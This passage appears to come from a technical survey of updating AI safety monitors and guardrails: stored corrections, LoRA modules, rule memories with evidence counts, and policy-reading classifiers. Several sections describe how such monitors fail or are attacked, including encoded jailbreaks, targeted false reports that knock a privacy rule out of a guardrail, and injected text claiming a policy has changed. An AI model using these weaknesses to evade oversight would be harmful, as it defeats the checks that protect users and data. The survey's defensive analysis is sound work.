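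The team then ran the classifier on 931 documents from the 1990s and 2000s and corrected it whenever it was wrong. Afterwards they tested it on its past corrections and on 914 documents from 1982 to 1991.

| Method | Corrections needed | Accuracy on past corrections | Accuracy on earlier documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 415 | 52% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 408 | 50% | 67% |
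| Fine-tuning with periodic retraining on all corrections | 403 | 83% | 67% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts weight changes | 672 | 27% | 19% |
| Defer, a small network that takes over on some inputs | 506 | 41% | 33% |
| Memory, which blends stored values | 780 | 20% | 21% |
| GRACE | 381 | 82% | 81% |

GRACE remembered its corrections about as well as periodic retraining did, and it did much better on the earlier documents. (MEND normally trains on extra data that this test didn't provide, so its scores may be unfairly low.)

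But GRACE's corrections rarely helped with later documents. The original classifier was right on 55% of the 931 documents, so without updates it would have made about 419 mistakes. GRACE still needed 381 corrections, which it stored in 252 entries.

Accuracy on the earlier documents also fell from a reported 99% to 81%. GRACE never changes the weights, so every new error must come from an earlier document that landed inside some entry's radius. The real drop may be smaller, because the paper reports the 99% for these documents in one place and for the training data in another.

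Some of those errors might be correct under the newer rules. If the earlier documents had the merged labels, as 99% accuracy would suggest, then a free speech case that the updated classifier moved to "First Amendment" counted as a mistake. The standard forgetting measure also treats correct changes like this as errors. The paper doesn't separate corrections caused by the new categories from corrections of ordinary mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that GRACE can incorporate corrections while the rules are changing, but not how reliably it replaces an old verdict.

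### LoRA and AdaptiveGuard

Other systems store corrections in LoRA modules, which can change a model's behaviour in more complex ways than a single replacement value. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$h=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $h$ is now its output, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. If $W_0$ is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 weights. With $r=4$, $B$ is 768 by 4 and $A$ is 4 by 768, so together they contain 6,144 weights, about 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

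AdaptiveGuard, the small guard that Yang and colleagues compared with Llama Guard, puts everything it learns after release into one LoRA module. The team designed it with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customers talk to an AI assistant. It doesn't wait for someone to report a missed attack, but looks for prompts unlike those in its training data. It stores the average internal state $\mu_c$ for safe prompts and for unsafe ones, and measures how far a new prompt's state $f(x)$ is from each:

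$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training prompts vary, and a difference counts for more in directions where they vary little. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it.

This test detected 95.5% of 1,050 jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its alarms were correct. That works out to about 33 false alarms on the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At the same rate, the clinics would get 350 false alarms a day. The team ran updates only on real jailbreaks, so it isn't clear what would happen if harmless but unusual prompts triggered updates too.

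When trained on one prompt at a time, AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), compared with four for Llama Guard (range 4 to 44). Each update took AdaptiveGuard 0.6 seconds. Attacks built on a fixed template were the easiest to learn, while requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu took longer. AdaptiveGuard's score on ordinary prompts held steady, though the tests can't rule out over-blocking.

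The design has two weaknesses in handling outdated corrections. Its trigger, like SESG's search for unusual conversations, would miss the patched converter calls. And because all the corrections share one module, the clinics couldn't remove the converter block without also removing everything else the guard had learned since its release.

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each batch of edits its own LoRA block and chooses between blocks with a lookup like GRACE's. Its definition of success includes label change, meaning that if the same input comes back with a new label, the model should use the latest one. When a new edit conflicts with a nearby cluster of older ones, MELO shrinks the cluster and deletes any edits left outside it. This helps remove outdated corrections, but it could also delete a nearby privacy correction. On the Supreme Court documents, MELO scored 92% on past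 corrections and 96% on earlier documents.

MELO's cluster centres move as edits arrive. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) found that the more often the centres moved, the more often MELO retrieved the wrong block. The paper's system, SoLA, gives each edit a separate LoRA module and never changes the module or its key afterwards. SoLA scored about 95% on past corrections and 97% on earlier documents.

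### Thousands of edits

A stored correction is of little use if it applies only to the exact wording that prompted it. *MEMOIR* (2025) tested this with 15,000 edits to Llama 3, using factual questions from the ZsRE dataset. GRACE scored 0.99 on the edited questions but only 0.28 on reworded versions, while the paper's own method scored 0.87 and 0.78. If the clinics' leaks varied as much as the reworded questions, a monitor that scored 0.28 would miss about 17 of the 24 attempts in a year.

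GRACE's scores on reworded questions vary widely between studies. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) measured scores between 0.01 and 0.06 across four larger models, while Yu and colleagues measured 0.94 on a small T5 model. One likely reason is that Yu and colleagues split each question's rewordings between the edits and the test, so GRACE could store several versions. The clinics could do the same by writing a few variants of each correction, but this would require more entries. Rizwan and colleagues report that GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 edits on one dataset.

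They trace the narrow reach to the internal states used for lookup, which reflect shared words more than shared meaning. The state for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" can be closer to the state for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" than the state for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" is. A monitor would have the same trouble. Converting a chart and saving it differs by only a few words from converting it and sending it outside, while two leaks of the same records may share almost no words. A radius small enough to allow the harmless conversion would therefore miss the reworded leak.

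HoReN, the system from Fang and colleagues, improves the lookup in two steps. It scales every state to length 1, so that only its direction matters. Then it moves the new state $q$ slightly toward the stored keys, which form the rows of $K$:

$$q\leftarrow\text{normalize}\big(0.9\,q+0.1\,\text{normalize}(\text{softmax}(20\,qK^\top)K)\big)$$

The softmax gives most of the weight to the keys that $q$ most resembles. A reworded question therefore moves toward its own key, while an unrelated question barely moves because it is about equally far from every key. With 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1, comparing directions raised the score on reworded questions from 0.07 to 0.33, and moving the state raised it to 0.93. After 50,000 edits, HoReN still scored above 0.89 on edited, reworded and unrelated questions.

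The unrelated questions in ZsRE are easy to tell apart from the edited ones. WikiBigEdit, a newer benchmark, includes questions that resemble an edit but should keep their old answers, and HoReN scored only 0.63 to 0.68 on those. A monitor faces many such cases. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, which contains 506,035 question-and-answer pairs based on changes in Wikidata, an open database of facts. The paper found that editing methods performed poorly at this scale and that looking facts up as text could work better.

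HoReN doesn't resolve label changes either. If a new edit contradicts a stored one, HoReN adds an entry and keeps the old one. Converter calls from before and after the patch would have nearly identical keys, and the lookup doesn't prioritise the newer one. Fang and colleagues list conflicts between edits over time as future work.

Growth in the number of stored corrections is a smaller problem than wrong lookups, and far smaller for an operator with only 50 corrections. HoReN adds about 4.08 million parameters per 1,000 edits, so 50,000 edits add about 204 million, or roughly 2.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model. GRACE made a small T5 model about a third slower, but the delay didn't increase as its list grew to about 4,500 entries.

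Some recent editing methods change the model's weights and remain stable over long sequences of edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports stable results over 10,000 edits, and *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies runs of 20,000 edits in which early edits made later ones more stable. These methods might suit durable constraints, but the edits share the same weights, so an operator has no separate entry to delete.

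### Deleting one correction exactly

Deletion is exact if nothing that remains in use was trained on the deleted data. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski et al., 2024) contrasts exact deletion with approximate methods, which adjust the trained weights and can't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

If correction modules depend on one another, deleting one exactly can require deleting others. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues train LoRA layers in sequence, each with the earlier ones active. Deleting data used to train the third layer therefore means removing that layer and all later ones. If the clinics trained April's invoice module with February's converter module active, deleting the February correction would mean removing both. To limit this loss, the team trains copies of the model on the data in different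 orders and, after a deletion, uses the copy that keeps the most layers.

SoLA avoids this dependence by training each module alone. To demonstrate deletion, Luo and colleagues removed the keys for four edited questions, and the model returned to its original answers. A fifth edit still worked because they kept its key. Five examples are a very small test, but the result follows from the design. Luo and colleagues call SoLA the first system to make edits reversible, although Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that GRACE's edits are easy to undo.

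Undoing an edit in GRACE takes slightly more work than deleting its entry. If the clinics deleted the entry for the anonymised table, the privacy entry's radius would stay at 0.8 instead of returning to 2. To restore the radius, they would have to rebuild the list from the remaining corrections in their original order. GRACE took 0.13 seconds per edit on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so rebuilding a list of 1,000 corrections would take about two minutes, compared with six hours to retrain Sangfor's guard.

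Deletion works very well for the converter. Once the vendor's patch is in place, the clinics delete February's entry and the original monitor handles converter calls again. It allows them, as it did before February, and needs no new training examples. The privacy entry is unaffected.

Correcting the converter block with new "allow" cases would work less well. If staff overturned a block on a call 0.4 from the converter key, GRACE would set the radii of both the old key and the new one to 0.2, and calls very close to the old key would still be blocked. Staff would have to keep correcting the monitor, and each correction would cover only a small area.

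The clinics should label each entry with its origin and expiry condition, as they would in a rehearsal buffer. In GRACE, at most one entry applies to each input, so the monitor can also attach that entry's label to every block. If the monitor blocks 200 converter calls a day and every block carries the label of a February entry that was due to expire with the patch, a reviewer can see why.

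## A guardrail that stores corrections as rules with evidence counts

GRACE stores corrections as lists of numbers, which only the model can use. *LiSA* describes a monitor, which it calls a guardrail, that stores corrections as written rules and counts the reports for and against each one. The underlying language model never changes. During the day, it allows or blocks each request, with any relevant rules added to its prompt. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns the reported errors into new rules, and the system rebuilds its memory.

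The counts are meant to keep one mistaken report from determining many later decisions. They could also help retire outdated corrections, because the guardrail drops a rule from the prompt when enough reports contradict it.

### Broad rules and local rules

The stronger model reads all of a day's reported errors together and writes at most three broad rules that generalise from them, each with a recommended verdict. One rule from the tests lets people in confidential roles share public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose no protected data.

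Broad rules fail when similar cases need different verdicts, so LiSA also groups all the cases reported so far by embedding similarity and looks for groups that contain both labels. For each mixed group, it fills in a template to make a local "allow" rule and a local "block" rule, listing the details that differ between the two sets of cases. One such group involved telling people that a friend had attended a public lecture. The "allow" cases tended to involve interfaith dialogue, while the "block" cases involved fringe groups with radical beliefs.

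Splitting a group can help only as much as its labels are mixed. If a group makes up a share $P$ of all traffic, and a fraction $\eta$ of its cases should be blocked, the best single verdict for the group is wrong on

$$P\cdot\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)$$

of all traffic, so local rules can't remove more errors than that. For the clinics, converter calls are 2% of traffic. If one in a hundred of them sends a patient's chart outside, the most that local rules could gain is 0.02%, even though those are the cases that matter most. Fortunately, LiSA makes local rules for any group with at least one case of each label, however small the possible gain.

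### What survives the daily rebuild

LiSA keeps every reported case and every broad rule that the stronger model has written. Each day it regroups the broad rules by similarity, keeps the most central wording in each group, and adds up the group's counts. It also rebuilds all the local rules from scratch. If it only added new rules to the old list, the memory would fill with overlapping rules and the result would depend on the order of the reports.

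When the stronger model writes a broad rule, LiSA sets the rule's starting counts from that day's reports. Reports with the same label count as supports, and all others count as contradictions. Later, if the rule appears in the prompt for a case and someone gives feedback on that case, LiSA adds one to the matching count. When similar rules are merged, LiSA keeps the starting counts, but it keeps the later additions only if the rule's wording stays the same.

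The starting counts don't depend on what the reports are about. If the clinics report one leak of health records and four dangerous converter calls on the same day, a new rule about health records starts with five supports. Some reports probably also count more than once. One rule in the paper has 170 supports, although no test stream had more than 500 cases and the base model got roughly 18% of cases wrong. Three rules written on one day each receive the whole day's count, and LiSA adds those counts together if the rules later merge. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses similar counts to rate online traders, but its method assumes that no feedback is counted twice.

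Losing the later counts could bring back an outdated fix. Suppose staff have reported enough wrongful blocks to remove the converter rule from the prompt. If the rule's wording changes in the next rebuild, the count of those reports could be lost and the wrongful blocks could return.

### The confidence gate

A broad rule enters the prompt only if LiSA has enough confidence in it. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the rule is right about the next case it applies to. LiSA starts by treating every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $s$ supports and $c$ contradictions, Bayes' rule gives

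$$\theta\sim\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)$$

LiSA's confidence in a rule is the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that $\theta$ exceeds with 95% probability. With no contradictions, it simplifies to $0.05^{1/(s+1)}$. LiSA adds the rule to the prompt if this confidence is at least 0.55. The table also shows the more lenient 10% quantile.

| Supports, with no contradictions | 5% quantile (LiSA) | 10% quantile |
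|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A rule's plain accuracy would be 100% in every row, so it couldn't distinguish a rule with one support from a rule with twenty. Under LiSA's settings, a rule needs five supports if nothing contradicts it, seven with one contradiction, and fifteen with five contradictions.

The formal guarantee is weak. It bounds the expected error of any rule in the prompt at $(1-0.55)+0.05=0.5$, which is no better than a coin toss. A rule with five supports and no contradictions does better, with an expected error of one in seven.

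The gate works badly for rare constraints. If the privacy officer's correction is the only report that day, the resulting rule has a confidence of 0.22 and stays out of the prompt. Unless another rule applies, LiSA then uses the base model alone, without showing it the January case. With two attempted leaks a month, the rule would have no effect until the clinics had missed and reported five of them, which would take more than two months. An operator should therefore let rules from people with the authority to set them skip the gate, or put those rules in a written policy.

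### Tests against three other memories

The team tested LiSA on three benchmarks. Two of them, PrivacyLens+ and ConfAIde+, come from Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, pairs each case from existing collections of inappropriate disclosures with a similar one in which sharing is fine. In one case, an insurance agent sends her clients' insurance information to a coworker in a direct message. The dataset labels this inappropriate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it, assuming the company had the usual security protocols. The third, *AgentHarm* (2024), consists of harmful tasks that take an AI agent several steps.

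The other systems in the comparison store different things:

- Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, keep a checklist for each kind of action. One copy of a language model revises, merges and adds checks. A second copy deletes any that seem redundant or wrong, or that block legitimate actions.
- Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synapse*, store complete records of successful computer tasks and retrieve the most similar ones. The LiSA team adapted this to retrieve past corrections.
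- Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, have an agent write general lessons from its own successes and failures. New lessons simply join the old ones, with no evidence counts.

The privacy tests each simulated ten days with 50 cases a day, and AgentHarm simulated five days with 60. At the end of each day, every system received the cases it had got wrong, along with their labels. The team then tested it on a fixed set of other cases, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm. (ConfAIde+ originally had only 540 cases, so the team must have added variants or reused some.)

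The table shows macro-F1 on the last day, which is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "block". Each score is an average over the three benchmarks and five runs, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the base model. For the last two rows, the team randomly flipped some of the reported labels.

| Labels flipped | Base model alone | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
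| None | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
| 10% | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

LiSA also did best on all three benchmarks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model. But ReasoningBank received only reported errors, without the successes it normally learns from. That version amounts to LiSA without local rules or a gate, so the comparison is better evidence that those two additions help than that LiSA beats the full ReasoningBank system.

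With correct labels, the local rules mattered much more than the gate. Removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.931. Removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959, but made results vary about twice as much between runs. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.917 with its gate, 0.883 with a gate based on plain accuracy, and 0.854 with no gate. Wrong labels hurt ReasoningBank more than Synapse, probably because a wrong general rule affects more later cases than a wrong stored case, which affects only very similar ones.

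Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite as the model that writes the rules lowered LiSA's score from 0.962 to 0.915, about as much as flipping a fifth of the labels did. Writing the rules takes about 2,700 tokens for each reported error, so the stronger model is probably worth the cost.

These results suggest that daily updates can add corrections without losing earlier ones overall, since the test set stayed the same. They don't show whether LiSA would keep a rule that applies twice a month, because the tests lasted at most ten days and the scores are averages over all cases. The systems also received feedback on every error by the end of the day, whereas the clinics might not hear about a leak for months.

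### How long an outdated rule lasts

After the vendor patches the converter, each report of a wrongful block can count against the February rule. This table, calculated from the Beta distribution, shows how many contradictions it takes to remove a rule from the prompt. The last column uses a higher threshold with the more lenient quantile.

| Supports | LiSA (5% quantile, threshold 0.55) | 10% quantile, threshold 0.7 |
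|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | never enters the prompt |
| 20 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 63 | 33 |

The rules with the most support take the longest to remove. If staff report one wrongful block a week, a converter rule with 20 supports lasts nine weeks, and one with 100 supports lasts more than 14 months. The monitor may block 200 calls a day during that time, but only the blocks that staff report count against the rule. The rule with 170 supports already has two contradictions and would need about 112 more before it was removed.

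LiSA can use separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that block. A threshold of 0.2 for blocking rules would let the January privacy rule take effect after a single report. But with that threshold, a converter rule with 20 supports would stay in the prompt until it had more than 50 contradictions. The team couldn't learn much from varying the two thresholds, because most surviving rules soon had high confidence.

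Old evidence keeps counting because the Beta model assumes that $\theta$ never changes, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. February's reports still count in full, even though the patch makes them irrelevant to whether the block is right today.

The old verdict can remain in the prompt even after the broad rule drops out. Once someone reports one wrongly blocked converter call, that case can join February's cases in a group with mixed labels. LiSA then makes a local rule for each verdict, treating a change over time as a boundary between two kinds of case. Local rules don't have to pass the gate, so an "allow" rule can appear the next day instead of after nine reports. But the "block" rule appears beside it, and the details meant to separate them may be useless if the log doesn't record the converter's version. The base model has to choose between the two rules, and it also sees up to five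 similar past cases, most of them probably from February.

The tests don't show which LiSA would choose, because each case's true label stayed fixed and the team flipped only some of the reported labels. In the limitations appendix, the team acknowledges that changing organisational norms and user expectations may shape real reports in ways the simulation doesn't capture. The score of 0.917 therefore measures resistance to wrong reports, not how quickly LiSA accepts a correct report of a new rule. The gate can't distinguish a false "allow" report from a true one made after the patch, since both change the counts in the same way. A useful experiment would reverse the right verdict on one group of cases halfway through and count the days until LiSA adopted the new verdict.

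Jøsang and Ismail suggested discounting old feedback. Before adding each new report, the system multiplies its counts of good and bad reports by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In their example, a trader receives 25 good reports and then 25 bad ones. Without discounting, the final rating is exactly neutral, even though the bad reports are more recent.

If LiSA used $\lambda=0.9$, a rule with 25 supports would drop out of the prompt at the second contradiction instead of the twelfth. The privacy rule would not fade during months without reports, whereas it would under a time-based schedule. But two false reports in a row would remove it, however many supports it had.

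AGrail could respond to the patch without any reports, because its second model can delete checks and use tools. With a tool that reads the converter's version number, it might drop the block the same day. But it could also delete the privacy check if it misjudged a case. AGrail can also be unstable with a weak model. With GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points across different orderings of the cases.

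The most reliable way to retire the converter rule is still for someone to delete it. With LiSA, this requires no training, but the clinics would also have to delete the February cases and every stored version of the rule, or the next rebuild could restore it. They would have to keep any cases where the converter sent charts outside, and they should recalculate the starting counts of other rules written on the same days.

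### Who may report an error

Randomly flipped labels are a reasonable model of careless users, but an attacker would aim false reports at one rule. If the privacy rule had five supports, a single false report of a wrongful block could push it out of the prompt. The same report could also create a local rule that allows the leak, because a group needs only one case of each label. The base model would receive this local rule with its one support and many nearby contradictions, and might ignore it. LiSA coped with randomly flipped labels, but the team didn't test repeated false reports about one rule.

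Honest reports can be biased too. Staff notice when the monitor blocks their work, but they may never learn that it let a leak through, so the privacy rule could collect contradictions faster than supports. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

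One defence is to give more weight to people whose earlier reports proved right. In Jøsang and Ismail's system, a report from someone with $r$ good ratings and $q$ bad ones counts as

$$\frac{2r}{3(q+2)+2r}$$

of a full report. Someone with five good ratings and no bad ones gets a weight of 0.63, and someone with three of each gets 0.29. A newcomer gets zero, which stops attackers from opening new accounts to file false reports. But a nurse who notices a leak and reports an error for the first time would also count for nothing.

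Attackers can also earn a good reputation before misusing it. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists this switching between good and bad behaviour, along with floods of fake transactions, among the known weaknesses of decentralised reputation systems.

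*Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026) explains that under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can accredit expert organisations as "trusted flaggers" of illegal content and withdraw that status if their notices are inaccurate. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who often submit clearly unfounded ones, according to the Act's text as reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

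The clinics could also give each correction an owner. Anyone could report a missed leak, but only the privacy officer could count a report against the privacy rule. Other complaints about that rule would go to the officer for review, without changing its counts or creating a local "allow" rule. The security team would own the converter block and could retire it on the day of the patch, without waiting for nine complaints.

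## Monitors that take their rules from a written policy

LiSA infers its rules from user reports. Many companies instead write a policy that lists what the monitor should block and allow, and they correct the monitor by editing the text. A clause stays in the policy even if it rarely applies, and deleting one leaves the others unchanged. This solves part of the clinics' problem, but a model still has to interpret the policy to decide what to block.

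Developers give a monitor its written policy in one of two ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input with every case. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers in advance on examples that a language model writes to illustrate the policy.

### Reading the policy with every case

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy's text, whereas a conventional classifier has to be retrained because it infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples.

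OpenAI first built this kind of monitor for its own use, in a tool called Safety Reasoner. It trained the tool by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the real risks. Some of the early rules are in effect temporary fixes, which OpenAI can replace faster than it could retrain a classifier.

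The main drawback is the extra computation. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute. The clinics' 50 corrections, at 40 tokens each, would add 2,000 tokens to each of 10,000 daily checks, or 20 million tokens a day before any savings from caching.

To save compute in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. The classifiers learned from labelled examples, so editing the policy doesn't change them. If the clinics copied this arrangement and their first-stage classifier lost the ability to recognize leaks, an email containing one would never reach the second model, even though the privacy clause was still in the policy. An outdated converter block in the first stage would do less harm, because the second model could clear the call.

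### Training on examples written from the policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call their policy a constitution. It lists both harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. They turn the constitution into a monitor in four steps:

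1. A language model without safety training writes requests that cover the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
2. The team varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks, using the earlier requests as the forbidden questions.
4. The team fine-tunes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, adding a pool of ordinary harmless material to reduce false alarms.

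The output classifier estimates at every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through. For an answer $t_{1:T}$ with label $y$, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum penalises wrong estimates after each token. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual next-token prediction loss and acts as regularization.

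An early version stood up to more than 3,000 hours of attacks by people competing for bounties, but it refused too many harmless requests. A model guarded by a later version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. These classifiers increased refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

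The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Its system uses 40 times less compute than a baseline classifier that reads each request and answer together. That baseline isn't the 2025 system, so dividing 23.7% by 40 doesn't give the new system's overhead. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

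Those refusal rates include some correct refusals, but they are close to false positive rates if nearly all traffic is harmless. At the clinics, 0.38% would be 38 actions a day and 0.05% would be five. OpenAI's documents on gpt-oss-safeguard give no false positive rate.

### One edit in both designs

Suppose the clinics' policy contains these two clauses in April:

- Block any action that sends health records outside the organisation.
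- Block every call to the file converter. (Security team, February. Delete when the vendor's patch is in place.)

In May the vendor patches the converter. If the monitor reads the policy with each case, the security team can delete the converter clause, and the change takes effect with the next action. February's labels are not in the monitor's weights, so the team doesn't need "allow" examples to outweigh them. The privacy clause stays as it was.

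If the clause is deleted, the policy no longer mentions the converter, and a model may rely on its own view of what looks dangerous. The team should therefore add a line such as "Allow ordinary converter calls unless they break another rule." The exception is needed because the monitor must still block a call that sends a patient's chart outside through the converter.

If the clinics train a classifier from the policy, they make the same edit, then generate new examples, train a new classifier from the base model, test it and release it. Until then, the old classifier keeps blocking 200 harmless calls a day. The delay would have been worse in February, when the security team needed a block within hours. They would probably have added a separate hard-coded block, which someone would have to remember to remove.

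The "allow" line matters even more in this design. Suppose the privacy clause generates 2,000 examples of leaks, and 200 of them go through the converter. If the clinics only delete the converter clause, those 200 may be the only converter calls in the training data, all labelled "block", and the new classifier could easily relearn the deleted rule. With 2,000 ordinary converter calls labelled "allow", only 9% of converter calls in the data would be harmful, so the classifier would have to distinguish calls by what they do.

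The pool of ordinary material may not include those calls. If the clinics fill it with actions that the monitor allowed between February and May, it will contain no converter calls. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting their harmless pool from contractors instead of production traffic.

Regenerating all the data also removes the translations, paraphrases and invented attacks derived from the February clause. If the clinics reuse old data to save money, they need to record which clause each example came from. The structure of *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier that also learns from a constitution, would help. Its developers finalize the constitution before generating any data, and divide each broad area into narrow subcategories that they use to balance and audit the examples.

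Subcategories also protect durable constraints. Even if leaks are rare in the clinics' logs, a generator can write as many examples of the privacy rule as the subcategories specify, so the number of examples in the training data no longer depends on how often the rule applies.

### How closely monitors follow the text

An unchanged clause is useful only if the monitor applies it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave the right label under every policy. It also includes F1 scores on two older moderation datasets.

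| Model | Right under every policy | OpenAI's 2022 dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scores in the first column may make the models look worse than they are. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score about 46%. A model that was perfect on nine policies and right only 46% of the time on the tenth would score the same. If the tenth were the privacy rule, the second model would get it wrong more than half the time, so the clinics need a separate score for each clause.

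OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. A monitor that reads its policy is easier to change, but not necessarily more accurate.

*SingGuard* (2026) introduces a guard for text and images and tests how models respond when the supplied policy departs from their usual standards. The test includes normally unsafe content that the policy allows and normally safe content that it forbids. The table gives the share of cases each model flagged, calculated from the reported accuracies.

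| Model | Normally unsafe, policy forbids | Normally unsafe, policy allows | Normally safe, policy allows | Normally safe, policy forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 52% | 26% | 6% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B-Thinking, a general model | 65% | 26% | 7% | 52% |
| SingGuard, slower reasoning version | 76% | 28% | 8% | 57% |

All three models responded to the policy, and SingGuard responded most. But each still flagged more than a quarter of the content the policy allowed. At that rate, even after the team deleted the clause, the clinics' monitor would block over 50 converter calls a day.

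The last column is more worrying for durable constraints. Many clinics legitimately send patients' records to a billing consultant, so a model may treat this as safe when a local privacy rule forbids it. Even SingGuard missed 43% of such cases. These rates are only a rough guide, because moderating text and images is different from checking an agent's actions, but they do show that a model can often fail to apply a rule that is in its policy text.

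Training can improve how well monitors apply written rules. *DynaGuard* (2025) trained guards to apply rules that users write, and tested them on rules they hadn't seen. Training on an equal mix of custom rules and ordinary safety data worked best overall, while custom rules alone didn't give the best results on standard safety tests. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained a guard on one policy and tested it on others.

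The most useful test for the clinics comes from *LPG* (2026). For 30% of the unsafe examples in DynaGuard's test set, it removes every rule the example breaks, changes the correct label to "safe", and shuffles the remaining rules. A monitor that still flags the example isn't following the policy. The clinics could run their recorded converter calls with and without the February clause before they rely on deleting it. They could also shuffle the clauses to check that the privacy rule works wherever it appears in a long policy.

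Clauses can also conflict. Suppose someone adds "Send patients their own records when they ask." An email that does this obeys the new clause but breaks the privacy clause, so the monitor has to choose between them. The clinics should write down which clause takes priority. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that read policies, requires guards to name every violated rule, which would make such conflicts easier to find.

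Developers can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning for the same purpose, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may contain invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy. Removing a clause and checking whether the verdict changes gives better evidence that the clause caused it. A conflict between clauses is harder to see in a trained classifier. If the generator writes similar emails with both labels, the classifier learns a probability somewhere between them, and nobody can tell from the policy which clause had more influence.

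An attacker may also put a competing rule in the content being monitored, such as an email claiming that the privacy policy has changed. OpenAI tested a similar attack in chat, using user messages written to override the system's instructions. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the general models they came from. Training them to apply policies evidently didn't make them better at ignoring instructions from the wrong source.

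### Replacing the model under the policy

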